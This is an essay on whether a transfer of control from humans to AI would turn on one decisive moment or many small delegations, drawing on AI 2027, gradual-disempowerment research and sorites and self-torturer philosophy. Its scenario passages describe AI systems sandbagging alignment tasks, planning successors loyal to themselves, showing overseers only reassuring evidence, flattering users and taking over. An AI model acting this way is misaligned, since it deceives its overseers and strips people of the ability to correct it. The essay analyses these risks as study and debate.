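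A legal act giving AI systems formal authority would be the easiest candidate for the decisive moment for historians to identify. The closest event in *AI 2027* is a 2029 deal in which the United States and China agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, that is supposed to help both countries flourish. The United States ceremonially replaces its old model. The deal is a sham because the old AIs designed Consensus-1 to serve their own aims. People had probably lost any realistic chance of control more than a year earlier.

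A legal act granting authority to AI systems would matter more if they reliably obeyed the law, since they would have no authority until the legislature passed it. But they would presumably also obey a repeal. The act could be a point of no return if it removed the power to repeal it, or if it gave the AIs something they had orders never to surrender, as with the missiles in *AI 2040*.

### The committee vote in *AI 2027*

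The two endings of *AI 2027* split at a vote in October 2027. A whistleblower has leaked a memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against its makers, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials in response. Concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the other, so two members switching sides would be enough to change the result.

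The committee has only circumstantial evidence against Agent-4, and nobody on it knows that Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. When researchers added random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies did better on some alignment tasks, as if they had been using some of their ability to do those tasks badly. Probes of its internal activity also found it thinking about deception and AI takeover suspiciously often. Less worried colleagues call this inconclusive and point out that DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is only two months behind. The chief executive proposes extra safety training and better monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

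If the committee votes to slow down, Agent-4 keeps running at first. OpenBrain locks the copies' shared memory, which forces them to write to one another in English. Researchers question isolated earlier versions and catch them giving contradictory answers, which provides enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The committee could have reversed its decision at any time during this work, but it couldn't have recovered the lead over DeepCent that OpenBrain lost in the meantime.

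If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes, and by November Agent-4 has produced Agent-5. Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees evidence that encourages trust and none that would make it stop. *AI 2027* describes December as "probably the last month" in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. People could probably still shut Agent-5 down then if they tried. But under the working definition, an action is open only if people could recognise it, and Agent-5 has given them little reason to think they should do so.

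Kokotajlo has since put the point of no return in this ending at around September 2027, a month before the vote. By then, Agent-4 was in a position to take over and OpenBrain had asked it to design its successor. September is a reasonable date if the point of no return is when AIs are on course to take over unless somebody intervenes. But it is too early under the working definition, because the committee could still vote in October to slow down, and in the other ending slowing down prevents the takeover.

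The vote's importance depends on how much better one choice was than the other. Suppose slowing down gave people a 0.6 chance of keeping control and continuing gave them 0.04. Since the committee was free to choose the better option, *p* was 0.6 until the vote and fell to 0.04 if the committee chose to continue. Now suppose Agent-4 could already have defeated almost any attempt to restrain it, so that slowing down gave people only a 0.06 chance. Then *p* was already very low before the vote, and the decisive event, if there was one, came earlier. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* raises this possibility by questioning whether OpenBrain could simply shut Agent-4 down.

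Even the better result, the slowdown ending, leaves AI systems making most of the important decisions. The October vote prevents a takeover but not a gradual handover. By July 2028, a new and apparently loyal system called Safer-4 has negotiated a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart. The committee could object, but Safer-4 has patiently persuaded it that every previous objection was wrong. Kokotajlo compares this arrangement to a child king whose word is law but whose vizier runs the kingdom.

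A story with two endings also needs a point where they split. Kokotajlo and colleagues finished the race ending first, then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. They were trying to predict the future accurately, and a small committee could plausibly make such a decision by a close vote. But the fork in their scenario is not evidence that the real transfer would have one.

### Few deciders, poor evidence and earlier choices

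Ten people on a committee are not humanity, but their decision can still be the decisive moment if it determines what happens to everybody else. The word "handover" is awkward, though, because the committee could have refused, while a farmer in Kenya or a member of OpenBrain's own safety team had no vote. Whether a few people can consent on behalf of everyone is a separate question.

People might recognise the decisive moment only afterwards. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that clearly felt like "I'm handing off trust now". In *AI 2027*, the strongest evidence against Agent-4 appears only after the committee votes to slow down. If it votes to continue, the next few months look like a success. A moment can still be decisive if nobody recognises it, just as a patient can miss the last date on which treatment would have worked. But advising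 people to be careful at that moment is of little use if they can't tell they are in it.

It may also be wrong to look for a single decisive moment. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* notes that control over AI systems and reliance on them can vary continuously, and that people can trust AIs with some tasks and not others. *Cyborg periods* predicts that AI systems will overtake people at different times in different domains. People could still lose control of AI research suddenly, since progress there might speed up further progress, but they need not lose control of the courts or the army at the same time.

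The objection I find hardest to answer is that earlier choices may have removed most of the real alternatives before anyone voted.

By October, OpenBrain had let Agent-4 run much of its daily work and its cybersecurity, and had left much of the monitoring to an older, much less capable system. American diplomats had already rebuffed China's interest in an arms control treaty, so slowing down meant risking the lead. Each of these choices made the vote to continue easier to defend.

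Long reliance on AI could also make the people who are supposed to decide less able to do so. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI systems erodes the skills that human overseers need. It is a position paper that draws on earlier research into automation, so it doesn't show how far this has gone at AI companies. A commenter on *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* describes a similar danger for whole institutions, which can continue to exist formally while losing the competence to take back control. The commenter argues that reviewing an AI's proposals doesn't exercise the ability to come up with them.

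A defender of the single decisive moment can reply that the earlier choices still left the committee divided 6–4, and that a vote can be decisive even if many other things helped to bring it about. That seems right about *AI 2027*, as long as slowing down would have worked. But the more the earlier choices had weakened that option, the less the committee had left to decide. Someone at OpenBrain who had objected to putting Agent-4 in charge of network security might have done as much to keep the option open as a committee member who later voted to slow down.

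## The case that the transfer would consist of many small delegations

In *AI 2027*, a committee votes on Agent-4, but other writers expect people to lose control through ordinary decisions about costs, staff and policy that nobody presents as decisions about control. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described an early version of this view in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In his account, AI gets ever better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as lower reported crime or more wealth on paper, while people lose the ability to steer towards what they really want. He thinks there may never be a point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

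### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues turned this worry into an argument about institutions. Companies, governments and cultures have served people partly because people control them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. These institutions have also depended on people to do their work. A factory owner needs workers healthy enough to do their jobs, and a government needs people to pay its taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. This dependence has often forced rulers to consider subjects they would otherwise have ignored.

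AI weakens this second protection by making people less necessary. If an AI system does a job better and for less money, an employer who keeps a person in that job takes on a cost that competitors may avoid. As wages shrink, most people have less to spend, and spending is one of their main ways of influencing what companies produce. The state also has less reason to listen to them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to make sure its citizens are represented, much as some oil-rich governments tax their citizens little and give them little say. AI could also replace officials, police and soldiers, who can currently refuse orders.

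Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture is less familiar. In the past, beliefs that left people unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out with those people. If AI does the work, and also produces most of the books, films and conversation, ideas that are bad for people can spread without that check. The AI researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), thinks this is a great point, though he disagrees with much of what they say.

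Each of these losses makes the others harder to repair. Voters who want a share of AI profits need a government that responds to them, and to get one they need a public debate in which they can find each other and agree. Both are hard to get if AI companies provide most of the government's revenue and AI systems write most of the news. The same links could in principle protect people, since rich and well-informed voters are hard for a government to ignore. Kulveit and colleagues expect the links to work against people because AI weakens human influence in all three areas at about the same time.

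They claim that the resulting loss could be "effectively irreversible", and that it could plausibly lead to human extinction or something similar because it would be global and permanent. They reason that people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish and might no longer be able to claim it. The process doesn't require AI systems to dominate people, in the sense of actively exercising power over them. It would be enough for people to lose the ability to get what they want, or for AI systems to play the main part in deciding humanity's future. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites the philosopher Adam Bales for this distinction between domination and the other two possibilities.

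The word "effectively" makes this a claim about what people could realistically do, as in the working definition of a point of no return. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to estimate how much influence people have lost, but they don't identify a share of income or of government decisions beyond which recovery becomes unrealistic. *Position*, the version of their argument for a machine-learning conference, adds that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. That is worrying, but it isn't evidence that *p*, people's best chance of recovery, is already low or soon will be, because in 2025 hardly anyone had tried to make such a plan.

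### Collapse, dependence and the off switch

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI could ruin humanity's prospects. On the decisive hypothesis, very advanced AI causes an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe. She quotes Toby Ord's claim that a true existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history". On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

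She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made reasoned public debate nearly impossible, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these, but together they leave it so fragile that a modest shock could spread from one system to the next, as the failure of a single power station can bring down a whole grid.

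This story still includes a dramatic event, but, as in Kokotajlo's examples, the last chance to prevent it may come much earlier. If a town's rusting bridge takes two years to repair, turning back the lorry that would finally bring it down would delay the collapse by perhaps a week. Kasirzadeh lists what people would need to set critical thresholds, including historical precedents, expert judgement and continual monitoring, but she leaves the values for others to work out and doesn't try to say when a society's last chance would come.

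The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe may not even involve a triggering event. Society could keep running, perhaps very productively, with people no longer able to influence it, whereas in Kasirzadeh's scenario it collapses.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why people in such a society might not simply switch the AI off. (Wang is the Meta executive who in 2026 spoke out against a handover.) In its account, AI systems begin with emails and administrative tasks, then take on complex projects, whole departments and supply chains too large for any person to manage. Companies competing with AI-run companies need more AI to keep up. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Eventually, halting the systems would cut off people's livelihoods, and a country that removed AI from its armed forces would be at the mercy of one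 that hadn't. People give up power through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", without anyone seizing it.

Most of the reasons Hendrycks and colleagues give for calling this entanglement irreversible are about the losses that reversing it would cause. They compare AI with the power grid, which nobody could shut off without immense losses. The comparison is good, and it also suggests a way out. Rich countries depend completely on their grids, yet few people feel governed by them, because engineers can replace power stations one at a time and regulators can change the rules while the grid runs.

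So a society that can't switch its AI systems off might still be in charge of them, as long as they keep accepting new instructions. A commenter quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, would solve problems like gradual disempowerment. Corrigibility addresses the problem of the off switch better than the problem Kulveit and colleagues raise, because an AI system could accept every correction from the company that runs it while that company stops paying any attention to its workers, customers and neighbours.

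### Two companies that would both rather keep control

All these accounts rely on competition, and an invented example shows how it could work. Two freight companies, Northline and Southway, must each decide whether to keep human managers or let AI run the business. If both keep human managers, each makes 10 million euros a year. If only one delegates to AI, it takes customers from the other and makes 14 million, while the other makes 4 million. If both delegate, neither has an advantage and each makes 10 million again.

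The owners of both companies would also pay 3 million a year to keep people in charge, perhaps because they like to understand their own business. The table adds this 3 million to the profits of a company that keeps its managers. It lists Northline's total first.

| | Southway keeps managers | Southway delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Northline keeps managers | 13, 13 | 7, 14 |
| Northline delegates | 14, 7 | 10, 10 |

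Northline does better by delegating whether Southway keeps its managers (14 instead of 13) or delegates too (10 instead of 7). Southway's owners face the same numbers, so both companies delegate and each ends up with 10, though each would have had 13 if both had kept their managers. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the companies delegate ten kinds of decision one at a time, starting with fuel purchases and ending with investment, and each step has a tenth of these payoffs. At every step, an owner gains 0.1 million by delegating if the rival doesn't, and 0.3 million if the rival does, so a board that considered only the latest proposal would approve all ten. But once both companies have taken a step, each has given up control worth 0.3 million and made no extra profit. After the tenth step, the managers decide nothing. Delegating fuel purchases didn't give away control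 of the company, and neither did any later step, because each transferred the same tenth of it. The owners could therefore know the date of every delegation and still be unable to say when they lost control.

The result depends on the numbers. If the owners valued control at 5 million, keeping managers at both companies would be worth 15 million to each owner, more than the 14 million from delegating alone. Neither would want to delegate first, although each would still delegate if the other did.

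The companies might also do better if they compete year after year. With the original payoffs, suppose Northline will respond to any delegation by delegating everything permanently. Southway would then gain 1 million in the first year by delegating everything but lose 3 million in every later year, so it has a good reason not to delegate. But the threat only works while each company can see what the other is doing and no third company starts up without managers.

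Real companies are unlikely to start by choosing between people and AI. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's actual use of AI models, predicts that human workers will first compete with people who have AI assistants. Relying on an assistant is disempowering only in some cases, such as when it distorts a person's view of reality or leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own. But a team whose work no longer reflects its members' values could still win business by being faster, and human influence would then begin to decline before any company had replaced a manager with AI.

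### Backlash

None of the managers at Northline or Southway goes on strike, and no politician takes up their cause. In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that accounts of gradual disempowerment generally leave out such reactions. He examines Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh in detail, and finds many feedback loops in their scenarios, but all of them reinforce the danger and none slows or reverses the process. Kasirzadeh does mention resistance. In her example, citizens resist an increase in government surveillance, but this only leads governments to increase it further.

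Jedlička argues that people respond to what they believe is happening, which may differ from what is happening. A sound bank can fail because enough customers believe a rumour that it will. Similarly, voters might turn against AI because they blame it for layoffs that had other causes.

People who share a grievance can then organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters have used collective bargaining and strikes to demand rules on AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He imagines politics dividing between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or their autonomy to it. Personal feelings could push people either way. Some will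 grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will resent being managed by a machine.

He also doubts that the whole world would go the same way. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control over both the economy and public debate. This is a problem for the claim that disempowerment would be global. A country that kept its human planners could train another country's, much as the transport ministry might have borrowed planners from its neighbours. Competition could reduce these differences, but Kulveit and colleagues would need to show that it does so everywhere.

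Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development, deployment or governance. This could happen before the technology arrives, and might even prevent it from arriving. Politics would then have given people a visible moment of choice after all, without any technical breakthrough.

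This seems right as a criticism of the scenarios. A forecast in which billions of people lose their influence and hardly anyone objects is missing something. But people who object don't always succeed, and Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that future protesters would be weaker than the weavers were. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and governments have fallen because soldiers refused to shoot. A state with automated police and an economy that runs without human workers would be much less vulnerable to either. Jedlička knows that they expect AI-enhanced security forces to hold off a revolution, but he objects that they give the possibility of conflict too little attention.

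Whether people can stop the transfer therefore depends largely on when they try. Protest is powerful while companies and states still need people, but many people don't yet have much to protest about, and they lose power as their reasons to protest grow. If a majority wants to stop in 2032 and strikes lose their force in 2035, people have three years in which they could make a real choice, but if the dates are reversed, they have no such period. Jedlička's emphasis on anticipation helps his case here, since people who are frightened of what AI will do can act before it happens.

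He concedes that the future could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, or permanently. He doesn't estimate how likely any of this is.

A failed uprising might give historians the clearest date for the point of no return. Suppose a general strike would have an even chance of restoring human control. Then *p* is at least 0.5 until people try it. If the strike fails and the government then replaces every striker, *p* might be 0.05 by the end of the month.

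### The example of the kings

In a discussion under Davidson's essay, commenters applied the same question to the British monarchy, which Kulveit had cited as a case in which formal power stopped meaning much. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs descends from bodies that collected customs from about the thirteenth century. The king once had a good deal of say over these taxes and could spend the money. The service is still called "His Majesty's", but the king no longer has either power.

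A commenter replied that people did notice kings losing their power. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, George III lost the American colonies, and then Louis XVI was executed in France. According to the commenter, British kings gave up most of their remaining power peacefully only after these events. On this reading, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries, followed by peaceful surrender in the others.

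Both seem to be partly right. The decline of the monarchy included many events that nobody could have missed, so a gradual transfer need not be quiet. But it's hard to say which of these events ended royal government. Even the execution of Charles I didn't clearly end it, since his son was on the throne eleven years later. A transfer to AI might similarly include riots, landmark elections and even a war without any one of them being decisive.

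### Whether AI advisers would warn people in time

Davidson's main objection is that somebody would see the problem coming. If developers have solved alignment, presidents and chief executives will be able to consult truthful, superhuman AI assistants, which will tell them that they are about to lose their power. These leaders will want to know, and Davidson thinks there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. They would also have time to act. An AI takeover or a coup might be over before anyone could respond, but a gradual process lets people study the problem as it develops and gives them more reason to act as they lose more power.

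Davidson expects income to flow to whoever owns the AI systems and other capital, which could leave a very small group with extreme power, and he doesn't claim that things would turn out well for most people. But he doubts that this group would lose its power too. He guesses that everyone being disempowered despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, and that refusing to do so might be a grave mistake.

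Kulveit replied that even now, a few dozen people don't really control a large state or corporation, and that the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they direct it. He expects an AI system inside a government to serve the institution too, while the humans at the top approve whatever the system proposes. Davidson asked why those people wouldn't notice this and change the system's goals. Much of their disagreement is about how much power presidents and chief executives have today, which better AI forecasts won't settle.

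Kulveit also doubts that owning things would protect people for long, because property rights last only while a state enforces them. Davidson expects human customers to keep culture friendly to humans, since they will have the money. Kulveit answered that culture largely determines what customers want. He gave the example of anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, whose owners have almost no money but still influence what Elon Musk thinks.

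Even a perfectly truthful adviser might not help Northline. It would tell the owners that delegation will leave both companies worse off. But if they asked what to do, it would tell them to delegate, because that is their better choice whatever Southway does. To avoid that outcome, the owners need a binding agreement with Southway or a law that applies to both companies.

Davidson also expects AI to help with agreements, but in setting out the best case against his own view, he describes how this could fail. Before one country's AI could trust another's, it would have to inspect all of the other AI's code and training data for anything hidden. The second country would refuse, in case the inspecting AI passed its secrets home.

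In the same exercise, he imagines a market in which truthful assistants sell badly. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, and governments want AI that justifies their part in the race. The systems stay accurate about anything people can check but play down the long-term danger. A minority keeps using truthful AI, and everyone else takes its warnings as an insult. Davidson found this story more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely. Systems that have to be truthful where people can check may be truthful elsewhere too, and companies could keep honest models for their own use.

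If the warning arrives and leaders can act on it, they will face a decision like the committee's vote in *AI 2027*, with better evidence. But they could also receive the same warning every year and decide each time that the next delegation is too small to fight over.

### What "no clear moment" would require

Anyone who expects no clear point of no return, as Kulveit and colleagues do, would need to show more than that most delegations are small. Northline's ten steps were equal by assumption. In a real company, handing over fuel purchases may hardly matter, while handing over the right to change the AI's instructions could account for most of the loss. They would have to show that no such large step exists, or that different institutions take it at such different times that people's overall chance of recovery still falls slowly. They would also have to show that people lose the power to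 resist before enough of them want to use it, and that no legislature or group of leaders gets a real opportunity to stop the transfer in the meantime.

Those who expect a clear moment have to show that some event will come while people still have a good chance of keeping control, and that their chances afterwards will depend heavily on how it turns out. Showing that there will be protests or warnings isn't enough. A victory also has to last. If a parliament bans AI managers in 2031 and repeals the ban in 2034 because foreign companies are winning all the contracts, the 2031 vote won't have decided anything, however memorable it was.

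## Whether a process without a sharp boundary can have a point of no return

Northline's owners knew the date of every delegation but couldn't say when they lost control of the company. An old argument seems to show that they never lost it. Suppose a society makes 1,000 kinds of public decision, from school timetables to declarations of war, and hands them to AI systems one kind at a time.

1. People who make all 1,000 kinds of decision are in charge.
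2. Handing over one more kind never ends their being in charge. If people who make *n* kinds are in charge, so are people who make *n* − 1.
3. So people who make none of the decisions are in charge.

The conclusion is absurd, but anyone who accepts the premises can reach it by applying premise 2 a thousand times. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces it to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. In the version about wheat, one grain doesn't make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains don't make a heap either.

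The argument also works in reverse. People who make no decisions aren't in charge, and taking back one kind of decision never puts them in charge, so people who make all 1,000 kinds aren't in charge. An official who wants to approve the next delegation could use the original version, and a pessimist who thinks people lost control decades ago could use the reversed one. Since the same reasoning supports both, neither should rely on it.

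### Theories of vagueness

Premise 2 is a tolerance principle, a claim that very small changes don't affect whether a term applies. Most philosophers of vagueness think the premise is false or less than fully true, but they disagree about why.

Epistemicists think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. For example, people might be in charge if they make 412 kinds of decision but not if they make 411. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. Someone who correctly said that 412 was enough would be right only by luck, because 411 would have looked the same to them. Even supporters of this theory admit that it is hard to believe, but it has the advantage of requiring no change to ordinary logic.

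Supervaluationists think that speakers have never settled exactly what "in charge" means. Someone could draw the line at 300 kinds of decision, at 700 or anywhere between without misusing the words. A sentence is true if it is true wherever the line is drawn within that range. So it is true that people who make 900 kinds are in charge, and neither true nor false that people who make 500 are. It is also true that people stop being in charge at some single handover, because every acceptable line falls somewhere in the series. Premise 2 is therefore false, even though we can't truly say of any particular handover that it made the difference. Critics find this odd, and they also ask why the acceptable lines should begin at exactly 300, since that looks like another sharp boundary.

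Degree theorists hold that a statement can be partly true. "People are in charge" might be completely true when people make all 1,000 kinds of decision, half true at 500 and completely false at zero. In a standard version, an "if" sentence falls short of full truth by the amount that its second half is less true than its first. "If people who make 500 kinds of decision are in charge, so are people who make 499" is then true to degree 0.999. Each step is almost perfectly true, which explains why the argument is tempting, but over a thousand steps the shortfalls of 0.001 add up to 1. Any particular numbers are hard to justify, though. There may not even be a single scale, because a society that has kept control of its courts but not its army is neither clearly more nor clearly less in charge than one in the opposite position.

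An idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher Graff Fara also helps explain why people accept each step. Someone choosing a cherry tree for the garden gains little by distinguishing between two trees of almost the same height, especially while comparing those two. So they treat them as equal, and the boundary of "tall" never falls between the trees they are looking at. A minister is in a similar position when comparing this year's arrangements with a slightly more automated version, but not when comparing them with those of twenty years ago.

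### Vague words and hidden thresholds

People who say there is no clear line might mean that the words are vague, or that nobody knows where some real threshold lies. These two claims are easy to confuse. The words "shallow" and "deep" have no sharp boundary between them, but a particular car will still float off the road at a certain depth of water.

Suppose AI systems run a country's electricity grid, and people can switch them off and restart the grid by hand if at least 40 trained operators remain, but not if there are fewer. The country then has an exact threshold, which it may cross when one operator retires, even though the term "in charge" is still vague. *Vagueness* (Égré, 2026) describes vagueness in the broadest sense as uncertainty in representations, such as a vague memory of a trip. Whether the traveller missed the last train doesn't depend on how vague the memory is.

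A process can also have a sharp boundary without a point of no return. A constitution could declare that people are in charge if they make at least 501 of the 1,000 kinds of decision. If they made exactly 501, handing over one more would change their legal status, but they might be able to take that kind of decision back the next morning.

So a process without a sharp boundary can have a point of no return. The working definition is still somewhat vague, because it depends on people's best chance of regaining the power to decide, and that power can be read more or less strictly. On a strict reading, people have it only if they make most decisions themselves. On a looser one, they have it if parliament can replace any AI system within a year. For a slow decline, the two readings give different dates for the point of no return, just as two different levels of *e* do. But they give the same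 week if losing the fortieth operator makes recovery almost impossible on both. Historians could then agree on when the point of no return came while still disagreeing about when people stopped being in charge.

If the only problem is a vague word, people can choose a line, as countries do when they set a voting age. More research won't find the correct one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* discusses borderline cases under the heading "Inquiry Resistance". Choosing a line doesn't help with a hidden threshold. A law requiring the grid company to keep 30 operators would be precise and easy to enforce, but useless if a restart takes more. The country needs engineers to find out how many operators a restart takes, and some spare operators in case the estimate is too low.

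An epistemicist would reply that "in charge" also has a sharp but hidden boundary. But that boundary depends on how people use the words, so looser usage could move it without changing the number of people needed to restart a grid.

Real thresholds may be less exact than the one in this example. The chance of a successful restart might fall from 0.9 with 45 operators to 0.1 with 35, without any single retirement causing the drop. There would still be good reason to act before that many operators had retired.

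In other cases there is no threshold to find. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, compare two hypotheses about smoking. In the first, each cigarette adds a little damage until the smoker almost certainly develops cancer, while in the second, each carries the same small, independent chance of causing a fatal mutation. Delegation could resemble the second. If every handover had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving some AI system a position from which nobody could remove it, the chance that this had happened would be about 10 percent after 100 handovers and 63 percent after 1,000. The loss, if it came, would still happen on a particular day, but making each handover less risky would be more useful than looking for a safe number of them.

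### The Tale of the Slave

In the short story *The Tale of the Slave*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) tests intuitions about gradual changes of authority by asking readers to imagine that they are the slave. At first, a brutal master beats the slave on a whim. In the second stage, the master beats the slave only for breaking stated rules, and in the third he considers his slaves' needs and merits when he divides things among them. Then he requires only three days' work a week. Later, he lets them work for wages in the city but takes three-sevenths of what they earn, and he can still call them back in an emergency.

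In the sixth stage, the master lets his 10,000 other slaves vote on what everybody, including this man, must do. In the seventh, they let him join the discussion. In the eighth, he can mark a ballot, but the others look at it only if they split 5,000 to 5,000, which has never happened. In the ninth, they count his vote with theirs. Nozick then asks which transition made it no longer the tale of a slave.

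The last stage is meant to look a lot like democracy. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that the story is part of an argument that this way of governing cannot avoid violating people's rights. The blog post *A Heap of Slavery* takes Nozick's intended answer to be that none of the transitions ended the man's slavery, and argues that the story is more than a sorites. This seems right, because some of the steps are large. Four free days a week, for example, would transform a slave's life. The story is more persuasive if its point is that these are the wrong kind of steps to free him, since other people can decide what he must do in all nine stages. Readers who think he is free by the end can answer that his status changed gradually, or that an equal vote changed it, but they will have trouble with the final transition.

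That transition changes no result, because the man's ballot matters only when the others are exactly tied, whether they set it aside or count it with theirs. His power is the same in the ninth stage, so anyone who feels that he is freer is responding to his formal standing. In the transport ministry, formal standing could instead hide a loss of power. The minister still signs everything, so people feel that she is in charge, although her signature may not have changed a decision for years.

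The master in Nozick's story begins with complete power and seems to have none by the eighth stage, when the 10,000 make the rules. There was probably a last day on which he could have cancelled the vote and got everyone to obey him, even if there is no sharp answer to when he stopped being a master. Nozick had no reason to mention that day, since his question was about the slave.

### Quinn's self-torturer

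*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes someone who, unlike Nozick's slave, chooses every stage and still ends up in a terrible situation.

A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has settings from 0, which is off, to 1,000. Each week he can try out different settings before deciding whether to leave the dial where it was or advance it by one. If he advances it, he receives $10,000 but can never turn it down again. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so taking the money seems sensible every week. At the highest settings, though, he would be in such pain that he would gladly give up his whole fortune to return to 0. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000.

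Quinn thought the man should choose a reasonable stopping place before he starts and then keep to it. Suppose he chooses 300. When he gets there he will still prefer 301, but he knew that when he made the plan. According to *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015), Quinn held that a reasonable plan that correctly anticipated all the facts is still binding, and that only new information would justify revising it. The plan is a little like a promise, which people can have reason to keep even when breaking it would get them something they want.

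Tenenbaum and Raffman object that this is too strict. If someone plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26 instead, she has more money and can't feel any extra pain, so it is hard to see what she did wrong.

White's objection matters more for gradual delegation. Imagine that the man never makes a plan. He assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, takes the money every week and ends up at 1,000. He hasn't broken a plan, but he has clearly gone wrong. White would judge him by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the beginning, whether or not he adopted one. By the same standard, a government couldn't excuse itself by saying it never had a policy on how much to delegate.

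### Is every step worth taking?

Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that each turn of the dial can look worthwhile on its own, and try to explain how the series can still be a mistake. They compare it to writing a book. An author has to write on many afternoons, and reading one more newspaper article on any one of them would not ruin the book. But an author who always reads another article will never finish. That author is irrational over the whole period, though perhaps not at any moment within it, which Tenenbaum and Raffman call "top-down irrationality".

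Finishing a book is what they call a vague project, and so are having enough money and living a life relatively free of pain. A rational self-torturer must pursue both money and freedom from pain in an acceptable way. She may therefore refuse the money at some point, even though moving to the next setting would be better considered alone. If a stranger offered her a single turn of the dial and she knew there would be no more, she should probably accept.

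They also imagine an amnesiac self-torturer, who doesn't remember earlier turns, thinks his pain comes from an accident and expects no further offers. He seems rational at every stage but ends up in the same agony.

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, denies that every turn is worth taking. He thinks this claim is a tolerance principle, like the one about heaps, and is false for the same reason. He illustrates this by giving money and pain exact values. Each turn brings 5 units of benefit from money and increases the pain by about a third. The turn from 9 to 10 adds about 4.3 units of pain, so it is worth taking, but the turn from 10 to 11 adds about 5.8, so the man should stop at 10. If he continues to 16, he will be worse off than when he started. Real people's preferences are less exact, so there is still a first bad turn, but which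 one it is may be unknowable or indeterminate.

If one scale can measure both money and pain, Elson must be right that some turn does more harm than good. The change over the whole series is the sum of the changes at each turn, so gains at every turn can't add up to a loss. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether such a scale exists. Tenenbaum and Raffman think that beyond some vague level of pain, no amount of money would compensate. The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) replies that our interest in avoiding pain is graded rather than vague. People want less pain, and authors want a better book, without aiming for a vague level that would be enough. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, grants that advancing always satisfies the man's preferences best but denies that he always ought to do it.

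Elson admits that steps nobody can feel remain a problem for every view. If pain is bad only because of how it feels, it is hard to justify refusing $10,000 to avoid an increase nobody can feel. Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that some neighbouring settings must differ in a detectable way, or every setting would feel the same. For example, settings 5 and 6 might feel identical when compared with each other, even though 6 feels worse than 2 and 5 does not. This makes Elson's account more plausible, because a harm that can't be felt in one comparison can be felt in another.

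### How far delegation resembles the dial

A series of delegations can have the same basic structure. Each one saves money or time and does harm that is hard to notice, but many people would reject the final result if somebody offered it all at once. Suppose a society that delegated this way regrets the result, and the officials responsible ask their critics to name the wrong decision. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's view there may be no such decision, while on Elson's there is one but perhaps nobody can identify it. On either view, the critics' failure to name one doesn't show that the officials are blameless.

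Governments may resemble the amnesiac more than Quinn's original character, because ministers change every few years and each one sees mainly the current proposal. But a ministry has archives and can make forecasts, so it can more easily correct its ignorance and has less excuse for it.

The comparison with Quinn's self-torturer fails in other ways. Each of his steps up the dial is permanent by stipulation, whereas it is an open question which steps in delegation people could reverse. He can also try setting 1,000 in any week and then return to his previous setting, but no society can briefly try full dependence on AI and then return to its previous state. And his judgement stays intact as the current rises, while people who delegate may lose the skills they need to judge the next proposal, or stop wanting what they set out to protect.

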